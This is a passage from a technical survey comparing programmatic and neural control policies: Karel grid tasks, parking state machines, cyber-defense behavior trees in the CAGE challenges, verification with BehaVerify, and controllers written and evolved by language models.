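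The language includes loops and conditions, so a short program can describe a long repetitive behavior. But random programs rarely do anything useful, and changing one word can alter everything the robot does. The search method, LEAPS, therefore starts by learning a space where nearby programs behave alike. The researchers generated 50,000 random programs without reference to any of the tasks, and used them to train a network that compresses a program into a list of numbers and rebuilds the program from that list. An extra training objective encouraged similar lists for programs that behave similarly. To solve a task, LEAPS draws a batch of lists, turns them into programs, runs them, and draws the next batch near the lists whose programs earned the most reward. The resulting policy is an ordinary program that runs without the network.

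LEAPS earned the full score of 1.00 on the staircase (a 12×12 grid) and the maze (8×8). The same programs also scored 1.00 on 100×100 grids. Two neural policies did badly on the large grids, but a closer look at the numbers weakens the contrast:

- A recurrent network, which has an internal memory, received the same local perceptions as the programs. It scored 0.00 on the large staircase, but it had managed only 0.13 on the small one, so it had little to generalize. Only its fall in the maze, from 1.00 to 0.04, is a clear failure to generalize.
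- The other network saw the whole grid. Its input changes with the size of the grid, so the researchers had to train it again from scratch on the large grids. It scored 0.00, which is a failure to learn a large task and not a failure to transfer from a small one.

Rajabpour and colleagues tried a simpler network, with a hidden layer of only 32 units and no internal memory. Its inputs were the program's local perceptions and the robot's previous action. They trained it 30 times on each of five tasks. On four of them, it averaged 1.00 on both the small grids and the 100×100 ones. LEAPS had not fully solved two of these four even on small grids, scoring 0.45 for collecting a marker from every corner and 0.81 for adding markers to cells that already have one. In the fifth task, Harvester, the robot must pick up a marker from every cell. The network scored 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the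 large one.

The previous action matters because the perceptions alone are ambiguous. A robot halfway up a staircase can perceive the same surroundings whether it is going up or down. A running program can distinguish these cases by its position in the code, where "move" follows "turn left". A memoryless network has no such position, so the previous action serves as a simple substitute.

The local view helps because a network that sees only the neighboring cells can learn to keep a wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can instead learn features of particular 8×8 layouts. The Pong agents similarly benefited when Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agents' list of objects.

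### Leaving a tight parking space

The programs in NDPS and PROPEL have no modes that persist over time, so they cannot remember which stage of a maneuver they are in. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, used state machines for tasks that require repetition. One was to drive a car out of a space between two parked cars. A tighter space needs the same maneuver more times. The state machine they found amounts to this:

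```
MODE 1: drive forwards, steering left
   car in front within 0.31           -> mode 2
   far enough out of the space        -> mode 3
MODE 2: drive backwards, steering right
   car behind within 0.33             -> mode 1
MODE 3: drive forwards, steering right
   parallel to the lane               -> stop
```

The policy can loop between modes 1 and 2 any number of times, which is why it could work in a tighter space than any in training.

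Optimizing such a machine directly fails, because the search gets stuck at poor solutions. The method instead uses a teacher and a student. For each of several starting positions, the teacher works out a plan with no loops, which is a series of controls that each last a fixed time. The student fits one state machine to all the plans, merging similar segments into the same mode. The teacher then revises its plans so that they still reach the goal but are closer to what the student's machine can do. These steps repeat for a few rounds, until the plans and the machine agree.

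The two parked cars were 12 to 13.5 meters apart in training and 11 to 12 meters apart in the test. The state machine got out every time. The neural policy did well in training but badly in the test, because it had not learned a repeating maneuver. Networks did generalize on other tasks in the same paper, including swinging up a heavier pendulum and driving a weaker car up a hill. For every method, Inala and colleagues trained five policies and reported the one that did best in training. Their teacher also had a model of the car's physics, while the networks had to learn by trial and error.

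Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks, then tested each from 100 starting positions instead of testing only the best one.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

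In the tighter spaces, the state machines and the networks have practically equal average success, and both do poorly. The last two rows favor the state machines. An engineer can train many policies and keep only one that never fails in training. Six networks passed that check, but all six failed at least once in the tighter spaces. Two state machines passed it, and two state machines solved every test start, presumably the same two.

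However, at a rate of two successes in 30, five runs like Inala and colleagues' would produce at least one perfect state machine only about 29 percent of the time, so either they were lucky or their version of the method worked better than the repeat.

### Whether a good policy exists and whether training finds it

In all three test beds, the original comparisons changed other things besides the form of the policy. The programs often used fewer observations. A condition in a parking state machine tests one reading, while a network typically uses all of them and can pick up accidental correlations. In racing, the networks were better optimized for the training track, which left them less margin for sharper bends. Model size and complexity also differed, as the Karel results suggest. The recurrent network had the same local view as the small network and sometimes failed even on the small grids.

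The repeats cannot completely separate these influences, because the successful Karel network differed from the earlier ones in input, memory and size, and its training settings were also carefully tuned. Changing one of these at a time would show which matters most.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* gives two conditions for generalization. The policy's form must be able to express a policy that generalizes, and the training method must be able to find it. Inala and colleagues had named nearly the same conditions in 2020 and argued that state machines met both. In the repeat, at least two machines solved every test, which supports their claim about the first condition, but the other 28 did not, which casts doubt on the second. In Karel and racing, programs and networks could both express a good policy, and the changes in training made the neural one easier to find.

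Training can only find a policy that works on the test tasks if the training tasks are related to them. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the extreme example of an agent that learns long division and must then navigate. No learning algorithm could generalize from one to the other. Generalizing to larger Karel grids is much easier, because the view from any one cell looks the same on small and large grids.

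A readable program still has one advantage that does not depend on test scores. Anyone can see that the racing program's acceleration depends on only two sensors, so it cannot have memorized where the bends on G-Track-1 are. To be equally sure about a network with 29 inputs, an engineer would have to remove the other sensors and retrain it.

### A maze that calls for a queue

Even if networks can match programs on these tasks, they may not match them on others. Rajabpour and colleagues propose a maze with corridors two cells wide. The robot can follow a wall to the goal in an ordinary Karel maze, but in the wider one it can lose contact with the walls, and finding the shortest path requires a record of the cells it has already visited.

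FunSearch, which has a language model write and revise programs, produced a breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This algorithm examines all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. The program scored 1.00 on mazes of 20×20 cells, the size used during the FunSearch run, and on mazes of 100×100. Recurrent networks averaged 0.09 and 0.11 over 30 runs.

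The comparison is seriously flawed because the program had far more information than the task as described gives the robot, which is only the neighboring cells. The program's code reads the position of every wall and of the goal, then computes the whole route before moving. This let it use breadth-first search, which a robot walking through an unknown maze cannot do because the search jumps between cells that may be far apart. The researchers had criticized the same kind of confound in earlier comparisons. A fairer test would give the map to both policies or to neither. The networks also failed on the small mazes, so their score on the large ones is weak evidence about generalization.

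The idea behind the maze is still reasonable. A program can contain a queue that works for any number of cells, but networks have trouble learning one from rewards. The experiment shows that a language model can supply a well-known algorithm when the task requires it and the necessary data are available.

### Newer tests

More recent work has produced neural policies that generalize on related tasks. Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a single network to drive 100 unseen vehicles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The network did not receive each car's properties as input, so it had to adapt from what happened as it drove. The experiment tested new cars rather than new tracks, and it does not show how a program would have done.

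*Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (2026) reports a neural policy that succeeded in 94.44 percent of attempts and collided in 2.08 percent on four parking slots it had not trained on. The task differs from Inala and colleagues', so the success rate cannot be compared with the 18 percent in the tighter spaces. Like readable policies, the network chooses from a limited set of maneuvers. A set that was too small mixed different maneuvers together, while one that was too large left too little training data for each option.

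*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which every game has randomly generated levels. A program's score is its worst result over several levels, so success on one level cannot offset failure on another. New levels from the same generator are an easier test than parking spaces tighter than any in training, but worst-case scoring would suit the harder tests too. Under it, every network and all but two of the state machines would have failed on the 100 tight parking spaces.

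## Network defense: an evolved tree with neural networks at its leaves

A program that defends a computer network must handle attackers who can change tactics partway through an attack. In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built a defender for this situation as a behavior tree with neural networks in some of its leaves. They evolved the tree in a simple game, trained the networks separately, and then joined the two.

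### The network and its attackers

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in which entrants build a defender for a simulated network under attack. The contests run on CybORG, an open-source simulator.

The network in CAGE Challenge 2 has 13 machines: five user computers, three servers that support them, the defender's own machine, a critical operational server and three computers beside it. A scripted attacker starts on a user computer and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt its service. At each time step the defender can analyze a machine, place a decoy service on it that raises an alert, remove malicious software, or restore the machine to a clean state. There are 145 combinations of action and machine, and Potteiger and colleagues kept the 52 they considered meaningful.

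The defender receives 52 bits, four for each machine, which encode the type of program running there and how far the machine is compromised. It does not observe the attacker's moves. Every reward is a penalty, so the best possible score is 0. The defender loses 0.1 points per step for each compromised user or operational computer, 1 for each compromised server, 1 whenever it restores a machine, and 10 whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server.

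The challenge includes two active attackers. Meander explores the network one part at a time, while B-line starts with the network's layout and goes directly to the operational server. Potteiger and colleagues added a third, RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and changes to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30.

### Evolution in a firefighting game

Genetic programming has to test thousands of trees, and CybORG is slow, so the researchers evolved the tree in a much simpler game, in which a fire spreads through a random graph of 10 connected nodes. A fully burning node heats its neighbors, which take up to four steps to burn fully. In each step, the defender can place a drone on a node to make it visible, activate a drone to make the surrounding nodes visible too, or put retardant on a visible node to keep the fire out. In CybORG, these moves correspond to placing a decoy, analyzing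 a machine, and removing malicious software or restoring the machine.

The search could use nine leaves, five of them actions and four of them conditions. One action selects a defense strategy, another chooses which of the three operations to carry out, and the other three carry them out. One condition checks whether the current strategy can stay in place, and the other three each check whether a particular operation was chosen.

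Each run started from 16 random trees and a simple hand-written one that only handled the choice of strategy. The hand-written tree stayed in every generation as a preferred parent. After 200 generations, the researchers kept the tree with the highest fitness:

F(x) = c₁ · (visible nodes) − c₂ · (size of tree x) − c₃ · Σₜ (nodes burning fully at step t)

The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts. The middle term penalizes size to limit bloat. If c₂ were 0.5 and c₃ were 1, for example, a new branch of four nodes would have to prevent more than two node-steps of fire to be worth keeping.

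The best evolved tree reached a fitness of −19.45, exactly the score of a tree that an expert had built by hand. In outline, it works like this:

```
SEQUENCE
   FALLBACK
      condition: keep the current strategy?
      action:    select a strategy
   action: choose an operation
   then carry out the chosen operation:
      analyze, place a decoy, or remove/restore
```

The exact tie suggests that the search rediscovered the expert's design or an equivalent one. Few other arrangements made sense, because the researchers had written each condition to go with a particular action. They didn't have to arrange the nine parts by hand, but they had already done most of the design by writing those parts.

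### Where the neural networks go

The tree for CybORG has neural networks in two places. The node that chooses an operation contains two neural policies. Both were trained with PPO for 1,000 episodes, one against Meander and the other against B-line. The active policy takes in the 52 bits and outputs a specific action. If that action is a decoy, a fixed rule determines its type.

The condition "keep the current strategy?" uses a third network, a recurrent one that classifies the last five observations as Meander or B-line. It learned from examples correctly labeled by the simulator. When its classification changes, the tree switches to the other neural policy.

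The tree therefore determines when to change policies and in what order things happen, while the networks select which machine to protect and how.

### What the 39 percent compares

The researchers compared their defender with the winner of CAGE Challenge 2, an entry by a team from Cardiff University. The Cardiff defender also has a separate neural policy for each attacker, but it identifies the attacker during the first three steps and never revises that judgment. These are the average total rewards over 1,000 episodes against RedSwitch:

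| Defender | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cardiff winner, which cannot detect a switch | −32.03 |
| Hybrid tree with the trained switch detector | −19.56 |
| Hybrid tree that the simulator tells about the switch | −17.84 |

The hybrid tree lost 39 percent less than the Cardiff defender. Its detector gained 12.5 of the 14.2 points that perfect knowledge of the switch would have gained.

These figures show that detecting a switch is valuable, but they do not isolate the effect of the tree. A single if-statement could have added the same detector to the Cardiff program, but Potteiger and colleagues did not test that version. Against Meander alone and B-line alone, with no switch to detect, the tree scored slightly below the Cardiff defender. The researchers suspect overhead from running the tree, but the simulation advances in fixed steps, so slower computation should not affect the score.

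### What an observer can learn from the tree

Potteiger and colleagues also present the tree as a way to explain the defender. A display shows which nodes are active, so an operator can see when the defender changes strategy or places a decoy. They did not test the display with operators. If the defender restores the wrong server, the display shows that it chose to restore a server but not why it picked that one, because that choice depends on the neural network's weights.

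Researchers can also study a neural defender without converting it into a tree. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, studied the Cardiff winner and the third-placed entry this way. They ran 9,000 episodes, recorded the true state of every machine before each of the defender's moves, and counted what the actions achieved.

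About 56 percent of the Cardiff defender's actions were attempts to remove malicious software, but only 0.26 percent of its actions were removals on a machine where removal could work. It mostly attempted removals when it had no new break-in to respond to. Useless removals lost no points, so training did not directly discourage them, although the defender could have used those steps for something more useful. Both entries also restored machines too readily. In 65 to 70 percent of restores, removal would have worked just as well and avoided the penalty for restoring.

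The hybrid tree's diagram could not have shown that second fault, because a single node covers both removing and restoring. It also would not show that most removals achieve nothing. Claypoole and colleagues found both by counting outcomes, which requires access to the true state of the network. That information is available in a simulator but not to the operator of a real network.

### An alarm for unfamiliar situations

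A tree does make it easy to add a part. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, gave the same defender an alarm for out-of-distribution situations, using two new conditions and one new action. The alarm looks at transitions, meaning the previous state s, the defender's action a and the resulting state s′. It goes off if

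Pr((s, a) → s′) ≤ ρ

where the probability comes from a record of training and ρ is a threshold. To build the record, the researchers ran the defender for 10,000 episodes against each attacker, which gave a million transitions per attacker and took about 27 hours each time.

How often the alarm went off depended heavily on the threshold, ρ. At ρ = 0, the alarm goes off only for transitions that never occurred in training. It went off in 15 of 1,000 ordinary episodes against Meander and 1 of 1,000 against B-line. When ρ was raised to one in 100,000, it went off in all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B-line episodes, so the researchers set ρ to 0. They call the model a probabilistic neural network, but at that setting it in effect just checks whether a transition occurred in training.

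When the attacker switched from Meander to B-line, the alarm went off at the next step. The tree restored the affected machine and then changed to the other neural policy, and the alarms stopped. When the tree changed policies without restoring the machine, the alarms continued because the computer network was already in states that were absent from the new policy's training.

In another test, the researchers deleted everything the defender had learned about B-line, so the attacker switched to a strategy the defender did not know. The alarm still responded promptly, but it kept going off because the defender had no suitable policy to switch to. The stated goal is to hand such cases to human experts, but the published tree has no node for that and can only restore the machine. The researchers reported these switching tests as counts of alarms, which do not measure how much damage the attacker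 did.

*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) added more neural networks to the tree to infer the attacker's last move from changes on the computer network. These neural networks correctly identified the move and its target machine 95 percent of the time against the B-line attacker and 78 percent against Meander, which picks its targets more randomly. An operator gets more labeled nodes to watch, but the reliability of each label depends on the neural network that produces it.

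All of this training used known attackers. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) warn that such defenders may become brittle when attackers gain new abilities. They found that further training against newly learned attackers made the defenders more robust.

### Guarantees around an unreliable network

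An alarm is useful only if the agent has something safe to do when it goes off. The power-supply proof of Colledanchise and Ögren showed that one well-placed subtree can keep a robot safe whatever the rest of its tree contains. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, extended this idea so that the agent is also certain to reach its goal. Their tree has three parts:

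```
SEQUENCE
   FALLBACK
      condition: safe?
      action:    emergency controller
   FALLBACK
      condition: time left?
      action:    conventional controller
   action: neural network
```

The neural network controls the agent while the agent is safe and the time limit has not passed. The emergency controller takes over when the agent is near a danger zone. A slower conventional controller finishes the task once time runs out.

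For the guarantee to hold, the emergency controller must provably keep the agent out of the danger zone, and it must take over early enough that no other controller could cross the remaining margin in a single time step. The conventional controller must provably reach the goal within a bounded time. The neural network needs no proof beyond the limit on how far it can move the agent in one step.

Even with two proven controllers, the agent could get stuck. The conventional controller might move it towards the danger zone on its way to the goal, the emergency controller might push it back, and this could repeat forever. Sprague and Ögren prevent this by keeping the emergency controller active until the agent is well inside the safe region, at a point from which the conventional controller can reach the goal.

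A simulated test compared the total force each controller applied over time to swing a pole upright on a cart. The neural network alone needed 3.73 units, close to the optimum of 3.70, while the conventional controller needed 8.40. The combined tree needed 4.48, so the guarantees required about 20 percent more force than the network alone.

The cyber-defense tree does not meet these conditions. Restoring a machine resembles what an emergency controller does, but none of the papers on the tree proves that it keeps an attacker away from the operational server. The tree also lacks a conventional controller guaranteed to end an attack within a known time.

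A more recent paper, *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026), tries to build such conditions into the learning. It uses the theory of when behavior trees reach their goals to constrain the controllers that reinforcement learning produces.

### Verifying the tree and the network together

Sprague and Ögren's proof does not examine the network itself. Vanderbilt University, which produced the cyber-defense tree, also produced BehaVerify, a tool that can check a tree together with the networks in its leaves. Serbinowska and Johnson (2022) introduced the tool for ordinary trees in *BehaVerify*, and Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in a later *BehaVerify* paper.

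An engineer writes down the tree, how its surroundings can change, and the properties to prove. BehaVerify translates these for a model checker, a program that explores every state the system can reach. The model checker either confirms a property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it.

BehaVerify computes the result of a whole tick as one step. The obvious translation treats each visit to a node as a separate step, which makes the sequences very long. On a test tree with 263 nodes, the whole-tick method cut the time for one proof from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With 2,055 nodes, the proof took 2.24 seconds, whereas the node-by-node version exceeded its five-minute limit at 519 nodes.

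BehaVerify can handle a neural leaf by running the network on every possible input and storing the outputs in a table. Serbinowska and colleagues tried this with a simulated drone that flies to changing goals on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives the positions of the drone and the goal as four coordinates with ten possible values each, so the table has 10,000 rows. They trained two networks to imitate a standard path-finding algorithm. One reproduced the training data perfectly and the other was right 99.95 percent of the time.

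The model checker proved that neither network ever steers the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the perfect network always gets the drone to its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle. For the other network, it found a case in which the drone stops and never arrives. A single wrong answer can cause this, because a memoryless policy that keeps the drone in place receives the same input at the next step and makes the same choice again.

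BehaVerify also found a fault in a readable tree without any networks. Another research group had published a drone controller with more than 30 nodes and verified some of its properties. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree as closely as BehaVerify allowed and found that the drone does not always land when its battery is critical. The tree uses memory nodes, so it can resume a task it began when the battery was low but not yet critical, and skip the check for a critical level. The original group could have expressed this landing requirement in their own tool, but their specification did not include it.

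The table method would not work for the cyber-defense tree, because a network that takes 52 bits as input has 2⁵² possible inputs, more than four quadrillion. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos observed that only a small share of states ever occurs in the simulator. BehaVerify has other modes that express the network's calculations as formulas, but the published neural experiments use only tables. As with the toy Pong game, a proof would also need rules for the environment, and here those rules would have to cover everything an attacker might do.

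### Conditions that drift from their labels

A diagram of a hybrid tree is misleading if a condition does not check what its label describes. This matters more as researchers give trees conditions that work directly on images. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025) write conditions as ordinary sentences, and a large vision-language model checks whether each one is true of the camera image. Anyone can read such a condition, but running a large model at every check is slow and expensive.

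Moon and Cohen (2026), in *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, train a small network to answer the same questions. Training it by reward alone risks what they call semantic drift. Suppose a condition is meant to check whether an object is directly in front of the agent. If the wrong answer happens to trigger a useful action in some situations, training would reinforce that answer. The agent would perform well and the diagram would look the same, but the condition would no longer check what its label describes.

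Their method therefore adds a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ · (disagreement with the large model's labels)

The large model labels a limited set of examples in advance, and λ sets how strongly the small network must agree with those labels. Several answers may lead to a single action, so the method treats the answers along each path through the tree as one decision and adjusts them together. On seven tasks, the method did better than training on labels alone or rewards alone. The small network still agreed closely with the large model, but it can learn the large model's mistakes.

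The switch detector in the cyber-defense tree is less exposed to this problem because it learned from correct labels instead of rewards. It can still be wrong, but its training did not push it to detect anything other than the condition it is named for.

### Hand-written rules in CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 is a more complex contest, in which a team of agents defends the network and actions take several steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited the two usual neural baselines, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, with hand-written rules as controls.

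One rule chose which machines to restore more accurately than KEEP did, with 65 percent of its restorations correct by KEEP's own criterion, against 46 percent of KEEP's. It still scored 333 points worse, because the simulator discards any command sent to a busy agent but deducts a point for each discarded restoration. KEEP and H-MARL Expert check whether an agent is busy, although the challenge's documented observation omits this information. When the rule also waited for free agents, Rice and colleagues could no longer tell whether the rule or KEEP was better. Switching off KEEP's check lowered its score by about 100 points per episode.

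The same penalty accounts for about 40 points of the 51-point gap between the two neural defenders. A large score gap between a readable defender and a neural one in this contest may therefore have little to do with how well either chooses its actions.

A second problem is that KEEP's scores depend partly on chance. It picks its actions partly at random, so two runs of the same policy on the same 100 episodes can differ by up to 15 points. Scores vary far more between training runs. When Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in the procedure and retrained KEEP from three random starting points, the scores ranged from −190 to −317.

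CAGE Challenge 2 is a simpler contest, so its scores are not directly comparable, but training results can vary there too. Potteiger and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 episodes, which reduces the effect of chance within episodes but not in training. Chance in training could explain why their tree scored slightly below the Cardiff defender when the attacker kept to one strategy.

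## Control programs written and evolved by language models

People designed the building blocks of most of the evolved trees and wrote the rules that Rice and colleagues used as controls in CAGE Challenge 4. A language model can do both jobs. It can write a control program from a description of the task and revise it after a simulation, which is how FunSearch produced its breadth-first search for the wide maze.

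### How the search works

The method is genetic programming with a language model in place of random crossover and mutation. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, and Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, use much the same cycle:

1. A prompt describes the task, lists the policy's inputs and possible actions, and specifies the Python function to write.
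2. The language model writes a first population of programs. A person can also supply a working program to start from.
3. A simulator runs each program in several episodes and averages the scores. A program that stops with an error gets the lowest score.
4. The search picks parents, with a strong preference for high scores.
5. The parents' code goes back into the prompt, with feedback and an instruction such as to correct a weakness, adjust the numbers or try a different strategy.
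6. The language model writes new programs, the simulator scores them, and the best ones stay for the next round.

Random mutation changes a program without regard to what the change will do. In the DelFly search, it could replace a useful turn with a random subtree, and the damage could be detected only by simulating the flight. A language model was trained on a great deal of control code, so its first draft of a spacecraft controller may already brake when the descent is too fast. The model also gives variables meaningful names, divides the code into phases and adds comments, none of which genetic programming does.

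The same background can narrow the search. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write controllers for a simulated steel mill. In 52 separate searches, the model kept returning to textbook strategies, and half of the searches produced their best program by the fourth round.

### A lander and a racing car

MLES, a system by Hu and colleagues, gives the language model pictures of what each parent program did, such as a single image of a spacecraft's successive positions, so it can look for the cause of a failure. They tested it on lunar landing and on a car-racing task in which the policy receives a small color image. GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 2,000 programs per search, which cost about 42 cents for the racing task.

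The neural policies were trained with PPO for the same number of episodes, 10,000 landings or 8,000 races. On the lander, a score above 1 means a safe landing in every trial, with extra credit for saving fuel. On the car, a score of 100 means completing every track. The figures are averages over five runs.

| | Lander, training | Lander, test | Car, training | Car, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
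| Evolution without pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Neural policy (PPO) | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

On new tests, the programs were slightly better than the network at racing and slightly worse at landing. The programs had an advantage because their search started from a controller that already partly worked. Without that controller, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667 on the lander in training, although the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.013. The language models had probably also seen published solutions to both tasks, which are standard exercises.

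The pictures helped most on the car. Hu and colleagues call them the main reason for the system's success, citing an experiment in which removing the two instructions that use pictures lowered the lander score to 0.629, the same as the starting program's. But those instructions are also the ones for correcting weaknesses and adjusting numbers, so the experiment removed far more than the pictures. The row "Evolution without pictures" is the fairer comparison and shows a much smaller loss. In another test, a text list of the lander's coordinates helped nearly as much as an image. The best program improved by 3.6 percent with the text, 4.4 percent with the image and 1.2 percent with neither.

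Letting the 16 final programs vote on each action raised the lander's test score from 0.819 to 0.901, above the neural network's score. An auditor would then have to read 16 programs and also account for the effects of the vote.

Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a lunar lander, comparing three kinds of prompt with about 45 calls to the model for each. Prompts that included episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task led to successful landings 40 percent of the time, compared with 22 and 16 percent for the two kinds with less information. The rewards varied so much between runs that this ranking is uncertain.

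A longer search with the best prompt, using about 200 calls, produced a 59-line program that landed successfully in 70 percent of attempts. A PPO network trained on a similar amount of simulated experience succeeded in 60 percent, but its average reward was higher, at 214 compared with the program's 144.

Guo and colleagues' average scores suggest that the program's failures were worse than the network's, although they present the program's higher success rate as an advantage where safety matters. A landing counts as a success at 200 points or more. Even if every success scored exactly 200, the program's failures averaged only 12 points. If successes averaged 250, the program's failures averaged about −105 and the network's about 160. Since a crash subtracts 100 points, the program probably failed by crashing, while many of the network's failures may have been safe landings that wasted fuel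 or missed the center of the pad.

### Reading the evolved lander

Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt of the 59-line program. Rewritten as rules, in which the first match within a phase decides, it looks like this:

```
HIGH (height above 0.6)
   falling faster than 1.0                    -> main engine
   tilt above 0.05 or rotation above 0.1      -> right engine
   tilt below -0.05 or rotation below -0.1    -> left engine
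MIDDLE (height 0.2 to 0.6)
   falling faster than 0.5                    -> main engine
   x above 0.1 and moving right above 0.15    -> right engine
   x below -0.1 and moving left above 0.15    -> left engine
   tilt above 0.05                            -> right engine
   tilt below -0.05                           -> left engine
LOW (height up to 0.2)
   falling faster than 0.2                    -> main engine
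   x above 0.1                                -> right engine
   x below -0.1                               -> left engine
NO MATCH                                      -> no engine
```

Here x is the distance to the right of the landing pad. The plan is easy to follow, with the permitted speed of descent dropping from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2 as the craft nears the ground. The program keeps the craft upright when it is high up, and lower down it also steers the craft back toward the pad.

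It is harder to see whether the rules carry out this plan. Suppose the craft is upright at x = 0.2 and height 0.4, moving right at 0.2 and falling at 0.3. The second rule of the middle phase matches, so the right engine fires. In the same state, the best program from Hu and colleagues fires the left engine, and so does the hand-written controller it evolved from. The simulator numbers its engines the same way in both studies, so only one of these choices can push the craft back towards the pad.

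The tilt rules match those in Hu and colleagues' program, which lands well, so the excerpt's drift rules are probably reversed. A comment beside one of the drift rules describes it as correcting a drift to the right, so a reader who saw only "right engine" next to "rightward drift" would have little reason to suspect a mistake. Other rules in the full program may compensate for the reversal, but if they don't, it could explain some of the failed landings.

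### Games with opponents, and evolution from pixels

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a policy controls a small group of units in battle against enemy units. LLM-SMAC has a language model write decision-tree code for these battles, and *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it won nearly all of them, on both simple and complex maps. However, the enemy units follow the game's own fixed program, so a policy can specialize in beating that program, as the DEFCON trees may have done.

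PolicyEvolve tries to avoid this by having each new program play against a pool of earlier ones. A language model reads the match records and suggests changes, and the program joins the pool once it wins more than 60 percent of its matches. Lv and colleagues report that PolicyEvolve beat other ways of prompting a language model, but that comparison doesn't show how it would do against a neural policy.

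Genetic programming without a language model has also been used to play games from the screen image. In *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis*, Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues evolved graphs of simple operations that can be written out as code. They tested each candidate under several conditions to avoid fragile solutions. The human and evolved figures below are averages unless marked otherwise, and the neural network figures are the best reported scores.

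| Game | Human | Evolved program | Best evolved program | Best neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 19.5 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 26.1 | 28 | 34 |
| Bowling | 160.7 | 172.2 | 223 | over 200 |

These policies do not need object positions from the game's memory, unlike the distilled Atari trees. They match the best networks on Pong and are close on Bowling, but even the best one trails both people and networks on Freeway. Three games are a small sample, and all three have simple graphics. Berghegger and colleagues state that an expert could fully explain the resulting policies, but do not claim that one has done so.

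Language models can also write practice levels while genetic programming evolves the policies. Jorgensen, Nadizar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Policy Search through Genetic Programming and LLM-assisted Curriculum Learning*, using levels of increasing difficulty. How well it worked depended on the language model, the prompts and the order of the levels.

### Proven safe, but stuck

Siboni and colleagues checked what a language model had written more thoroughly than most. In their steel-rolling task, a hot slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it reaches a target thickness. The program chooses how much to thin the slab on each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The best program scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. They did not test a neural policy.

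They then audited 174 programs automatically. Z3, the solver that Bastani and colleagues used for Pong, proved that none of the programs ever rolls the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the permitted reduction or requests a negative reduction. The proofs cover all inputs within set ranges, provided the program finishes without an error.

The best program still failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range of the search, while the hand-written controller failed on 2. In one of the five, the slab had reached 5.400015 millimeters and the target was 2. The remaining 3.400015 millimeters was just over the mill's maximum reduction of 3.4. The program's rule for the final pass applies only if one pass can remove the whole remainder, so it did not apply. The next rule set a reduction of about 0.5 millimeters. The mill does not act on reductions below 1 millimeter, so the slab stayed the same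 and the program repeated the request until time ran out.

None of the audited properties required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line property that would have exposed the fault: the program must request at least 1 millimeter whenever that much remains and the mill permits it. BehaVerify's drone that stopped short of its goal had the same kind of fault, but in that case the engineers checked for it.

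The audit software had faults too. An early version "proved" for 63 programs that the reduction grows with the slab's thickness, because its analysis used an outdated constant. After the correction, it could not prove this for any program.

### Behavior trees written for robots

A language model can also write a behavior tree from an instruction, without an evolutionary search. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, trained a small model with one billion parameters on 5,204 pairs of task descriptions and trees. The model can run on the robot's own computer. A validator like CommandSwarm's checks each tree, and the model tries again if the tree fails the check.

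With this check, every tree was well-formed and used only permitted actions. The robot completed 47 of 52 simulated tasks, but only 12 of the 16 hardest. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode completed 37 of the 52, or 44 when the prompt included an example tree. GPT-5 had no special training in the required format, so part of the small model's lead came from familiarity with the format.

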